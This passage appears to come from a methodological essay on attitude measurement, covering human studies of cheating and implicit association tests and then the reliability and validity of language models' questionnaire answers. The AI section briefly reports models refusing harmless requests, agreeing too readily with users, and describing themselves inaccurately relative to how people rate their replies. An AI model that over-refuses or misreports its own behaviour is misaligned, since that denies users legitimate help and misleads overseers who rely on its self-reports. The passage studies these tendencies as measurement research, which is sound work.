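One study used survey data on the 1984 American presidential election to estimate how strongly each respondent favoured Ronald Reagan over Walter Mondale, based on 44 statements and feelings about the two candidates. The estimates accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in how people later said they had voted. Using them raised the probability of correctly classifying a respondent as a Reagan or Mondale voter from .58 to .87.

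This answers the charge of circularity but only weakly supports the rest of the theory. An opinion of two candidates closely matches a choice between them, so Ajzen and Fishbein's principle also predicts a strong relation. Kaiser and Wilson did not test whether behavioural costs put the responses in the expected order, because the survey's items were not designed with such an order in mind. A model with a separate attitude to each candidate fitted the 44 answers significantly better, although it predicted votes only slightly better.

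Researchers also disagree about whether attitudes better predict difficult acts or easy ones. Schultz and Oskamp (1996), in *Effort as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, proposed that attitudes better predict behaviour that takes more effort, and found support among students in a demanding recycling programme. But a meta-analysis of 466 results that Ajzen and colleagues cite found lower correlations for more difficult behaviour. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, compared these two views with the possibility that the relation follows a curve.

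Under the Rasch model, attitude and behaviour correlate most strongly for acts of moderate difficulty and more weakly for very easy or very hard ones. Suppose half of a population has an attitude of 1 and the other half −1. For an act with a difficulty of 0, 73 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second will perform it, and attitude and behaviour correlate .46. If the difficulty rises to 4, the figures fall to about 5 per cent and less than 1 per cent, and the correlation drops to .13. A difficulty of −4 would give the same low correlation because nearly everyone would perform the act. A study that compares easy acts with moderately hard ones should therefore find a stronger correlation for the harder acts, while a study that compares moderately hard acts with very hard ones should find a weaker correlation for the harder acts. This could explain some of the conflicting results,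 even though attitude has the same effect on the log odds of acting at every level of difficulty.

### Predicting one act on one occasion

Aggregation makes a general pattern of behaviour easier to predict, but not any single act within it. Weigel and Newman's index correlated .62 with attitude, yet a campaigner who wanted to know which residents would sign next week's petition would still have to rely on a correlation of about .29. If half the residents sign and half have favourable attitudes, that correlation means about 65 per cent of the favourable half and 35 per cent of the others will sign. A campaigner using attitude to predict who signs would be wrong about more than a third of the residents.

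A specific question can predict a single act better than a general one because the answers also reflect circumstances that affect only that act. In the invented population above, a perfect measure of the general tendency to protect the environment could correlate at most √.20 ≈ .45 with one act on one occasion. A perfect measure of the tendency to perform that act could correlate up to √(.20 + .30) ≈ .71. The other half of the variation comes from events on the day, which people cannot take into account when they answer weeks earlier.

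## Consistent answers that misreport the attitude

A person can answer a well-matched question the same way every time and still misreport her attitude. Corey's 1937 study raises this possibility because its attitude scale had a reliability of .91 but correlated only .02 with actual cheating.

Alvernaz Mulcahy (1967), in *The Relationship Between Overt Verbal Attitude Responses Toward Cheating Behavior*, describes Corey's procedure. University students filled in an unsigned questionnaire of fifty statements about cheating in exams. For each statement, they marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed, or that they were undecided. They also took five weekly objective tests and graded their own papers. Corey measured cheating by how much the students changed their answers while grading.

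McNemar concluded that the scale had missed the tendency to act that Corey wanted to measure. But the correlation could also be low if the students answered truthfully and something other than their attitude determined who cheated.

### Other explanations for Corey's result

A student who gets every answer right has nothing to change, however relaxed she is about cheating. Suppose tolerant students secretly correct 40 per cent of their errors and strict students 10 per cent. Half of each group make 10 errors over the five tests, and the other half make 50. The tolerant students then change 4 or 20 answers, and the strict ones 1 or 5. Attitude correlates .61 with the number of answers changed, but perfectly with the share of errors changed. Differences in the number of errors can therefore weaken the correlation considerably, but they would bring it close to zero only if the strict students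 also tended to make more errors.

Alvernaz Mulcahy's own study suggests that errors on a test do matter. She measured students' attitudes to cheating and, three weeks later, played them a taped lecture on statistics and gave them a 30-question test. She secretly recorded their answers before they graded their own papers. From 184 students she selected 33 who had cheated and 33 of the same sex and class who had not. The two groups had similar attitudes to cheating and similar course grades, but differed in the number of errors they made on the test. Part of that difference was inevitable, because a student who made no errors could not have cheated when grading.

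Cheating may also vary from day to day. Alvernaz Mulcahy cites a five-day study of seventh-graders in which two-thirds of those who cheated did so only once. But Corey measured cheating on five tests, so such variation is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as .02.

A poor match between the statements and the act is harder to rule out, because a student may condemn copying from a neighbour but see no harm in correcting a slip on her own paper.

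Attitudes and cheating are sometimes correlated. Among 193 undergraduates who had three chances to cheat while scoring tests, those who cheated reported more favourable attitudes to cheating than the others. But people may also adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. In an experiment by Mills that Alvernaz Mulcahy describes, sixth-graders who resisted a temptation to cheat became stricter about cheating, and those who gave in became more lenient. This can produce a correlation even if attitudes don't influence who cheats. Corey avoided the problem by measuring attitudes at the beginning of the semester.

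Finally, the students may not have reported their real attitudes. *Socially desirable answering* is the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. According to Ajzen and colleagues, it is the bias researchers identified earliest and have cited most often, and it offered a ready explanation when attitudes failed to predict behaviour. Corey's questionnaire was unsigned, which should have reduced the temptation to answer this way. But he had to match each form to a student to calculate a correlation, and any student who suspected this had a reason to hide their real attitude.

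### How a score can be reliable and mostly bias

To include such bias in the mathematics, we can split the true score of classical test theory into two parts. A student's score on the attitude scale is then

X = A + B + e

Suppose each student's score on an attitude scale is the sum of her attitude (A), a bias that recurs each time she answers (B), and random error (e). The three are uncorrelated, and A accounts for .20 of the variance in scores, B for .71 and e for .09. If the students fill in the scale twice, both A and B recur, so the reliability is .20 + .71 = .91. But the scores correlate only √.20 ≈ .45 with the attitude.

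Repeating the scale cannot reveal this, because the correlation between the two sets of scores depends only on the sum of A and B. The table shows four ways to divide the same .91 between A and B. The last column assumes that attitude and behaviour correlate at .60, that the bias is unrelated to the behaviour, and that the behaviour is measured without error.

| Share of attitude | Share of bias | Reliability | Correlation with attitude | Correlation with behaviour |
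|---|---|---|---|---|
| .91 | 0 | .91 | .95 | .57 |
| .60 | .31 | .91 | .77 | .46 |
| .20 | .71 | .91 | .45 | .27 |
| 0 | .91 | .91 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging many repetitions does not help much either. Ten rounds of the scale in the third row would raise its reliability from .91 to .99, but its correlation with the attitude only from .45 to .47. Spearman's correction also makes little difference. Dividing the observed correlation of .27 by √.91 gives .28, although the true correlation is .60.

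The bias distorts the correlation only because its size varies from person to person. A constant error, like the one in McNemar's example, would leave it unchanged.

Even the mixture in the third row cannot explain Corey's .02 if the bias has no connection with cheating. With a correlation of .50 between attitude and cheating, the scores should still correlate about .22 with cheating. But students who cheat may be more eager than others to condemn cheating on paper. If the bias correlates −.24 with cheating, the expected correlation is

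√.20 × .50 + √.71 × (−.24) ≈ .02

A moderate tendency among cheaters to hide their views would therefore be enough to cancel out a real relation between attitude and behaviour in the data. These shares are invented, so the calculation does not establish that this happened in Corey's study, but it does show that his two figures are compatible with such a relation.

Bias can also improve a forecast. McNemar describes a man who speaks against card playing at church but privately enjoys it. His public answer misreports his taste, and he will probably repeat it whenever someone asks him there. It does not predict well what he does at home, but if the congregation votes on whether to ban card games, it may predict his vote better than his private opinion would.

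### How researchers look for the bias

A researcher needs information that does not contain the same bias to separate attitude from bias. A high retest correlation does not provide it. In DeFleur and Westie's photograph study, attitude scores taken five weeks apart correlated .96. The scores were related to whether participants agreed to be photographed, but Alvernaz Mulcahy notes that a third of the participants acted inconsistently with the views they had expressed.

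When a question is about behaviour, researchers can compare the answers with what people did. Holleque (1982), in *Cheating behaviors of college students*, studied 158 students in three psychology courses who corrected their own examinations. She recorded who cheated and set out to find how many students would admit it.

Who gives false answers matters more to a forecaster than how many there are. Suppose 40 of 100 students cheat, half of the cheaters admit it, and none of the others falsely confess. The survey estimate of cheating will be 20 per cent instead of 40, and admissions will correlate only .61 with cheating, even if all 100 students would give the same answer next week. If 20 students confessed but were no more likely than the rest to have cheated, the estimate would still be 20 per cent, but the correlation would be zero.

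The question must also be about the behaviour that the researcher observed. In 1960 Freeman and Ataöv asked 43 students directly whether they had ever cheated in an exam, and compared their answers with their actual cheating. Of these students, 38 said yes, and the answers did not correlate significantly with cheating. As Alvernaz Mulcahy points out, a student could truthfully say yes because of an earlier exam and still not cheat in the one studied. The study therefore does not show how many students lied. Because only five students said no, it also had little chance of finding a relation.

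Nobody can check an attitude against a record in this way, so some researchers instead try to measure the tendency to give approved answers. They ask people whether they have virtues that society approves of but hardly anyone has, such as never resenting a request for a favour. People who claim many such virtues are probably exaggerating, and researchers can allow for this when they analyse the other answers. Bernardi and LaCross, in *Data Contamination By Social Desirability Response Bias In Research*, argue that this bias contaminates many of the variables that researchers have used to explain student cheating. The weakness of the method is that a few people really are unusually considerate, and the adjustment treats their honest answers as exaggeration.

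### Questions with a hidden purpose

Researchers can also measure attitudes without letting people know what the measure is for. Ajzen and colleagues describe two kinds of technique developed for this purpose. The first disguises the question, and the second records reactions that people can hardly control, such as heart rate, sweating palms or pupil size.

Freeman and Ataöv tried several disguised questions about cheating. One questionnaire, presented as a survey about honour systems, asked how many college students cheat. They expected cheaters to assume that others behaved as they did and so to give higher estimates. None of the disguised measures correlated significantly with actual cheating. But a student might give a high estimate because she knows that cheating is common, so the measures may have failed because such answers are weak evidence of a student's own cheating, rather than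 because the questions were disguised.

Other disguised measures were too unreliable. In one kind of test, people make up stories about pictures, and judges score them for signs of a motive such as the wish to achieve. Alvernaz Mulcahy reports correlations of about .95 when the same stories were scored again, but only .22 between scores from two sets of pictures in one study. Judges could therefore agree closely about a story even if it revealed little about its author's lasting motives.

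Physiological measures often recorded how aroused people were rather than whether they were for or against something. Few studies tested whether any of these methods predicted behaviour better than open questions, and in those that did, open questions predicted it better. Ajzen and colleagues therefore see no evidence that the indirect methods came closer to people's true attitudes. These findings also weaken the claim that dishonest answers explain why attitudes predicted behaviour poorly. They don't refute it, because the indirect measures had serious flaws.

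### Implicit tests and 250 outcomes

Researchers tried again in the 1990s with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In a version about race, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one part, white faces and pleasant words share one key, and Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. In another part, the pairings are swapped. Someone who is faster in the first part gets a score that researchers interpret as a preference for white people. Because people have to respond quickly, they should have little chance to make themselves look better.

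*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared the IAT with three related tests. The *single-category IAT* uses only one group, for example Black faces. In *evaluative priming*, a face appears for a fifth of a second before each word that people classify. In the *sorting paired features* task, people sort combinations of a face and a word into the four corners of the screen.

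More than 120,000 volunteers took part through a research website. In each session, the website randomly assigned each volunteer one of the four tests and one of ten topics, such as race, age or weight. Volunteers also answered 25 questions about that topic, including which policies they supported, how much contact they had with the group, and how they expected to react to its members. This gave 250 outcomes across the ten topics. At least 1,099 people contributed to each comparison.

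Axt and colleagues estimated internal consistency from the four quarters of each test, and retest correlations from people who happened to take the same test on the same topic more than once. The last column of the table shows the average correlation divided by the square root of the retest correlation.

| Test | Internal consistency, range over topics | Retest correlation | Average correlation with outcomes | Corrected for error in the test |
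|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category IAT | .62–.76 | .39 | .098 | .16 |
| IAT | .73–.85 | .35 | .079 | .13 |
| Sorting paired features | .40–.65 | .34 | .062 | .11 |
| Evaluative priming | .24–.55 | .13 | .028 | .08 |

A correlation of .079 accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in an outcome. If half of people have high IAT scores and half support a policy, about 54 per cent of high scorers will take the side that a high score predicts, compared with 46 per cent of low scorers.

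### How much of the weakness is unreliability

The IAT's retest correlation of .35 is low, and McNemar would hardly have accepted it for an attitude scale. But a measure with a reliability of .35 could correlate up to .59 with a perfectly measured outcome, and correcting for this error raises the IAT's average correlation only from .079 to .13. The retest estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval from .25 to .45, but even a reliability of .25 would give a corrected correlation of only .16.

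The outcome measures also contain error, because each was a single question. If their reliability is .58, the average that Alwin and Krosnick found for survey questions about attitudes, correcting for error in both measures gives a correlation of about .18, which still accounts for only 3 per cent of the variation. For a true correlation of .50 to appear as .079, the IAT would need a reliability of about .04.

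Even these corrections may be too large. The IAT is much more consistent within a session than between sessions, so part of each score may reflect the person's state at the time. People answered the outcome questions in the same session, so that state might have influenced those answers too. If the relevant reliability is the internal consistency of about .80, the corrected correlation for the test is only .09.

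Reliability cannot explain the differences between the tests either. The single-category IAT had a slightly higher retest correlation than the ordinary IAT. By Spearman's formula, this should have made its correlations with the outcomes about 6 per cent higher, but they were 24 per cent higher. The single-category IAT was also less internally consistent in every topic, so a researcher choosing between the two by internal consistency would have picked the worse predictor.

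### What else may weaken implicit tests

Axt and colleagues think the single-category test did better because its content matched the outcomes more closely. More than three-quarters of the outcomes mentioned only the stigmatised group, for example older workers but not younger ones. The ordinary IAT compares two groups, so its score also depends on associations with the group that the outcome leaves out. This is a problem of compatibility, and they recommend a single-group test when the outcome is about only one group.

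Axt and colleagues tested the idea by rescoring the IAT using only the trials that showed the stigmatised group. The new scores correlated significantly with 74.8 per cent of the outcomes, compared with 59.6 per cent for the full test. Axt and colleagues describe these correlations as stronger overall, but the average they report is lower for the new scores (.062) than for the full test (.079), so it is unclear how much the rescoring helped. Once the researchers had taken people's self-reported attitudes into account, the single-category test predicted as many of the outcomes that mentioned both groups as the IAT did. Compatibility also cannot explain this result.

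Meissner and colleagues suggest that IAT scores contain systematic error from *recoding*. Suppose the test uses flowers, insects, and pleasant and unpleasant words. When flowers share a key with pleasant words, people can ignore the categories and press one key for anything pleasant. When flowers share a key with unpleasant words, this shortcut fails, and they have to switch between two tasks. People who switch easily lose less time, so their scores will be smaller regardless of what they think of flowers or insects. Scores from IATs on unrelated subjects also correlate, as one would expect if part of each score reflects how people handle the test.

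Such differences between people can persist from one session to the next and so count as reliability. If half of the IAT's retest reliability of .35 came from them, the associations would account for only about 18% of the variation in scores. If those differences were also unrelated to the outcomes, the correlation between associations and outcomes would be about .19 instead of .13, which is still weak.

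Newer versions of the IAT change the key assignment unpredictably from trial to trial, which makes the recoding shortcut harder to use. Meissner and colleagues cite evidence that this can improve prediction, but they warn that recoding may sometimes reflect something that influences behaviour. In that case, removing it would discard useful information.

They add that the IAT usually measures what people like, not what they want. A man who has just eaten a large dinner still likes chocolate but does not want any, and whether he takes a piece may depend more on what he wants. The test also records associations between ideas, which are less specific than beliefs. Someone may associate exercise with pain because she believes it hurts her or because she believes it relieves her pain, and she would act differently in each case.

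All 250 outcomes were self-reports, and Axt and colleagues acknowledge that implicit tests might be better at predicting more automatic behaviour, such as body language. But earlier meta-analyses of the IAT that included behaviour also found weak correlations. Meissner and colleagues report that in one of them, 90 per cent of correlations were expected to fall between −.14 and .32. Some outcomes may be easier to predict than the average suggests, but few correlations in this range are strong.

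Implicit tests could still be useful if they improved on predictions made from self-reports alone. After accounting for self-reported attitudes, Axt and colleagues found that the single-category IAT improved the prediction of 159 of the 250 outcomes, compared with 87 for the ordinary IAT. But each comparison included more than a thousand people, so even very small improvements could be statistically significant. In the earlier meta-analyses, adding the IAT to self-reports explained only another 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in the outcome.

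## How consistent a language model's answers are

Researchers also give questionnaires to *large language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treat the answers as evidence of a model's values or personality. A model's answers about its own values, traits or likely actions are its *self-report*. Random error limits forecasts based on a model's self-report, just as it limits the gym manager's forecasts. But models differ from human respondents, and a reliability figure for a model can mean several different things.

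### Asking again without memory

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "agree" has a probability of 70 per cent and "disagree" 30 per cent, the model will answer "agree" in about seven runs out of ten. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which gives nearly perfect retest agreement, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes. But a model split 51 to 49 between two answers then looks as consistent as one split 99 to 1, so the setting only hides the uncertainty, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

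A model also has no memory of earlier conversations unless someone supplies it, so Kelley's objection about remembered answers does not apply. A researcher can run the same prompt hundreds of times and come close to the endless repetitions that define a true score, which nobody can carry out with a person.

Agreement between such runs is *rerun consistency*, and it is often high. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing patients filled in a symptom questionnaire. For 30 per cent of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a retest reliability of .93 for survey respondents simulated by GPT-5.4, compared with an average of .78 in published studies of people. The comparison favours the model because people's views and moods can change between two interviews, whereas the model stays the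 same. Open-ended writing varies more. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 per cent of the variance in models' output to repeated sampling.

*Wording consistency* is how closely a model's answers agree when the researcher rewords the question or changes its format. It can be low even when rerun consistency is almost perfect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports correlations of at least .965 between runs, but an average correlation of −.07 between answers to direct questions and answers to scenario questions on the same topics.

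### Comparing models and describing one model

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between respondents, so it depends on who the respondents are. A little noise can scramble the ranking of 25 models that answer almost alike, but it would hardly change the ranking if their answers were very different.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this effect in a model that grades texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of required points and got 4.7 per cent of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then simulated a grader with that error rate and varied only how much the science answers differed in quality. The Kuder–Richardson reliability of the verdicts ranged from .01 to .68, although the grader was equally accurate throughout.

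A researcher describing a single model needs to know how much its average answer would vary if she repeated the measurement with new wordings and new runs. The standard deviation of those averages is the *standard error*. She doesn't need a reliability coefficient or data from other models for this description.

Different errors also matter for describing a model and for comparing models. A sterner instruction that raises every model's score by one point makes the description of each model inaccurate but doesn't affect the comparison between them. Some papers, such as *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), therefore report both a relative coefficient and an absolute one, which counts every source of variation as error.

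Comparisons between models are also imprecise because there are few models to compare. With 25 models, a correlation of .50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about .13 to .75. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent, and many share a developer, training data or an earlier version.

### What thirty reruns leave out

Suppose a researcher asks many models how strongly they agree that an assistant should ask before deleting a file. The models' average answers over all reasonable wordings have a variance of 1.0. Rewording the question moves each model's answer in its own way, which adds a variance of 1.5, and random sampling adds 0.5. If she uses w wordings and runs each one n times, the wording part shrinks with w, and the sampling part with the total number of runs:

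reliability across wordings = 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5/w + 0.5/(w × n))

If she reruns exactly the same prompts, however, the effects of their wording recur. They then count as true variation and move into the numerator:

agreement on rerunning = (1.0 + 1.5/w) / (1.0 + 1.5/w + 0.5/(w × n))

| Design | Agreement on rerunning the same prompts | Reliability across wordings | Standard error for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
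| One wording, run once | .83 | .33 | 1.41 |
| One wording, run 30 times | .99 | .40 | 1.23 |
| Ten wordings, three runs each | .99 | .86 | 0.41 |
| Thirty wordings, one run each | .98 | .94 | 0.26 |

The last three designs all need 30 answers from each model, and their rerun agreement is practically identical. But the score's reliability across wordings is only .40 with one wording, and adding reruns cannot raise it. Using ten wordings raises it to .86.

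If the models' average views correlate .60 with some perfectly measured behaviour, scores from one wording will correlate .38 with it and scores from ten wordings .56. A researcher who wrongly uses a reliability of .99 to correct the single-wording result will divide .38 by √.99, still get .38, and conclude that the relation is weak and that measurement error has nothing to do with it. Readers therefore need to know what the researcher varied before they can interpret a reported reliability of .99.

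This calculation uses *generalizability theory*, which extends classical test theory to several sources of error at once. Messing applies the theory to measurements that involve language models, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses it to work out whether an audit of models' brand recommendations needs more reruns, more models or both.

### How much wording, order and format change the answers

The variance of 1.5 in the example is invented, and real figures differ widely. Messing reports two cases in which wording hardly mattered. When three models judged whether chatbot responses were safe, the choice of model accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the overall result and the wording of the prompt for less than half a per cent. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four wordings. But both tasks give the model a fact or a rubric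 to go by, which questions about values and personality usually don't.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to models ranging from 1 billion to more than 400 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training). In the main experiments they used temperature 0 to minimise sampling noise. They put the questions in 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. Each conversation included the earlier questions and answers, so changing the order also changed the context in which the model answered. Larger models were more consistent, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations over 0.3 on a five-point scale.

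The effect such variation would have on a comparison also depends on how much the models differ from one another. If their average answers to a question differ with a standard deviation of .6, noise of .3 leaves a reliability of .80. If the standard deviation is only .2, the reliability is .31. But a personality score averages several questions, which cancels some of the noise.

Tosato and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither helped. First, they replaced items that describe human experiences, such as being "depressed, blue", with items about how a chatbot behaves, but the answers varied just as much. Second, they had models reason step by step before answering, which generally made the answers vary more between runs. The models usually assigned higher probability to their final answers, but different runs produced different arguments, which led to different answers.

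The order of the answer options matters too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of an option or its full text. These changes don't affect what a question means, but the answers shifted significantly in every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift was often larger than .114, the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries.

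That benchmark suits the claim Khan and colleagues were examining, that a survey can show which country's values a model shares. The survey can't show this if reversing the options moves a model further than the typical distance between countries. But .114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale. Models might differ from one another by much more than countries do, in which case the same shifts would affect a comparison between models less.

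Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten survey questions to twelve models, using 30 introductory instructions that differed in tone and phrasing. They ran one version ten times to measure sampling noise. Their noise-to-signal ratio was the sum of the standard deviations from sampling and wording, divided by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1, meaning that this noise exceeded the variation between models, for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42 per cent.

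If all the noise came from wording and every model had a ratio of 1, a single answer would have a reliability of .50, and averaging the answers to ten wordings would raise it to .91. A ratio of 1 is therefore a good reason to distrust a study that uses one prompt, but not to discard the question. Adding the two standard deviations also overstates the noise, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, because independent errors partly cancel.

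The results also show why a question can be useful for comparing models and still describe one of them badly. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had one of the lowest typical noise-to-signal ratios, partly because several models always gave the highest rating. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 alternative versions. Most of those changes must have been small, since its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

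Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions. Counting these refusals as consistent answers would have made the model look perfectly reliable on both questions, so Nguyen and Ahmad excluded them.

### Changing the language or the persona

There is less evidence on how language affects models' attitudes. *DEPART* (2026) reports that, on tests of ability, particular pairings of model and language accounted for 7 to 9 per cent of the variance in scores, or about five percentage points of accuracy. The effect could be larger for value questions, because a model may have learned different opinions from texts in different languages, or smaller, because those questions have no wrong answers. Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, even of models built for Chinese or Arabic speakers, so they could not separate a model's values from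 the effect of the language.

Many studies also assign the model an identity. Nguyen and Ahmad first told the model that it was a human being, so its answers may partly reflect what it has learned about people in general. A detailed persona has a much stronger effect. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models answered a questionnaire on symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) while playing someone with few, moderate or many symptoms. The table gives the average scores for three ways of writing the persona.

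| Persona | Scale | Text | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few symptoms | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 15.1 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Many symptoms | 30.1 | 28.2 | 28.6 |

The models kept the three personas well apart however the researchers worded them, although the moderate persona's score moved by up to six points. Researchers can learn from this consistency how well the models follow a description, but little about how they would answer without one. Scores that are stable between conversations can also change within one. The simulated eating disorder patients had very stable scores when each conversation began afresh, but in four of five models the scores rose during a neutral dialogue.

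In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared how much the persona and the form of the prompt affect a model's answers. They gave 13 models five personas and wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the option labels (such as 1 to 5 or A to E), making 625 prompts for every persona and item. They read the probabilities of the answers directly, which removes sampling noise. Switching between two equivalent prompts typically moved the answers by half a point to a full point on a five-point scale. The instruction and the option labels usually had more effect than paraphrasing the item, and for many items the form of the prompt explained more of the variation than the persona did.

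These models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest ones, and the persona's influence grew with model size. Schwager and colleagues also note that their personas may have contained too little information about personality. As in Zhu's simulation, if the five personas hardly differ in the trait, they will account for little of the variation, however well the model plays them.

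### Why one study found excellent reliability

These results seem to conflict with the best-known evidence that models can answer personality tests reliably. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested 18 models with a 300-item personality inventory and a shorter one. The study combined 50 short biographies with five instructions and five ways of presenting the options, giving 1,250 profiles per model. A typical biography mentioned a favourite food or a parent's job.

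Flan-PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter model that Google trained to follow instructions, had an average reliability in the mid to high .90s. The version without this training had alphas between −.55 and .67. A negative alpha means that answers to items about the same trait tended to contradict each other, as they would if a model agreed with every statement. GPT-4o and several other instruction-trained models also had excellent reliability.

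But these figures describe internal consistency within one model, across the 1,250 profiles. Alpha is high when the answers about a trait rise and fall together from profile to profile, whatever the cause. If one instruction makes a model sound more outgoing in all its answers, this raises alpha. A model can have an alpha of .95 and still give different scores when a researcher changes the instruction, so the result is compatible with those of Schwager and colleagues.

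The length of the inventory also raises alpha. It has 60 items for each trait, and by the Spearman–Brown formula an alpha of .95 for 60 items corresponds to a reliability of only about .24 for a single item. A weak influence on all the answers is therefore enough to produce a high alpha.

Serapio-García and colleagues compared the long inventory with the short one, and scores for the same trait correlated .90 on average in GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the model responds to the meaning of the items, because the two inventories word them differently. However, both used the same biographies, instructions and option formats. Any effect these had on the scores would be a shared error, which raises a correlation.

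### A poor question or no settled disposition

When a model's answer changes with the wording, the question may be a poor measure, or the model may have no stable tendency to measure. Converse and Achen disagreed about the same problem in people's political opinions. Researchers can collect much better evidence about models than about people, because they can try hundreds of wordings without tiring a respondent.

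A researcher can reverse the order of the options to test whether a model's answers reflect more than that order. If a model answers "agree" in 80 per cent of runs when that option comes first and in 40 per cent when it comes last, the order biases the answers, but the average of 60 per cent suggests a slight tendency to agree. If the figures were 70 and 30 per cent, the average would be 50, which shows no tendency either way. The researcher can check the result by splitting the question wordings into two sets at random and correlating the models' averages on each. A high correlation means that the models differ in how they tend to answer this kind of question.

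Another way to test consistency is to offer a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking with a scale that had no midpoint, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison. The ranking therefore depended on the forced choice. This does not show that the model lacked a disposition, since always treating lives as equal is a consistent position. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 models comparing abstract values answered "equal" or "depends" 48 to 100 per cent of the time when those answers were available, though "depends" is harder to interpret as a settled view.

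Some changes in wording also change the question. Khan and colleagues asked models to rate cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, an applicant or a careers adviser, and treated these roles as interchangeable. The role considerably affected some of the models' preferences. But a manager and an applicant may have good reasons to want different things from a letter, so even a respondent with settled views could answer differently in each role.

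A language model can answer a questionnaire consistently without showing the same consistency elsewhere. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they gave to possible responses in scenarios. The models answered questions about the same trait or value consistently, but this pattern disappeared in the scenarios. It reappeared when human ratings replaced the models' probabilities, so the scenarios did not cause the difference. The models may have recognised the questionnaire's style and answered accordingly. Averaging more questionnaire items of this kind would make the scores more reliable but would not show that the tendency exists outside the questionnaire.

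## Whether language models' answers track their behaviour

To find out whether a model's consistent answers reflect a tendency that exists outside questionnaires, researchers have to compare them with what the model does elsewhere. Most earlier comparisons used personality questionnaires written for people. If these fail to predict a model's behaviour, this may be because words such as "talkative" and "forgiving" do not describe how models differ. Contreras tried to rule out this explanation by using statements about things chatbots actually do in a preregistered study, published as a single-author preprint.

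### Three hundred questions and 2,500 replies

Contreras began with 12 tendencies that researchers had observed in chatbots, such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests and adding detail nobody asked for. For each one he wrote 20 statements, such as "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer", and five scenarios with four possible responses. He put all 300 statements and scenarios to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each, always in a new conversation. The models rated on a five-point scale how well each statement described their typical behaviour.

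Using factor analysis, he sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five groups:

- *Responsiveness* is adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- *Deference* is keeping to what the user asked and withholding judgement.
- *Guardedness* is caution and a readiness to refuse.
- *Boldness* is originality and confidence.
- *Verbosity* is adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

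The scores hardly changed between runs and were internally consistent, with alphas from .93 to .97.

To observe behaviour, Contreras sent the models 20 messages in the style of ordinary users, such as a question about when the Roman Empire fell and a request for comments on a plan to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes. Each model replied to each message five times, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on five statements, one for each tendency. The behaviour in this study is therefore free-form text, and no model had to carry out a task or use a tool.

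### Self-descriptions and human ratings

Across the five tendencies, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. The table gives the results for each tendency. Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings in half.

| Tendency | Correlation with human ratings (95% interval) | Reliability of the ratings | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
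|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .47 | .68 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .31 | .55 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | .62 | .78 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .50 | .70 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .31 | .56 | .71 |

The ratings contain a lot of error, but not enough to explain why the correlations were so low. Correcting for error raises the average correlation only from .09 to .15. Guardedness shows this most clearly, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. If the true correlation were .50, the observed one should have been about .39, but it was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

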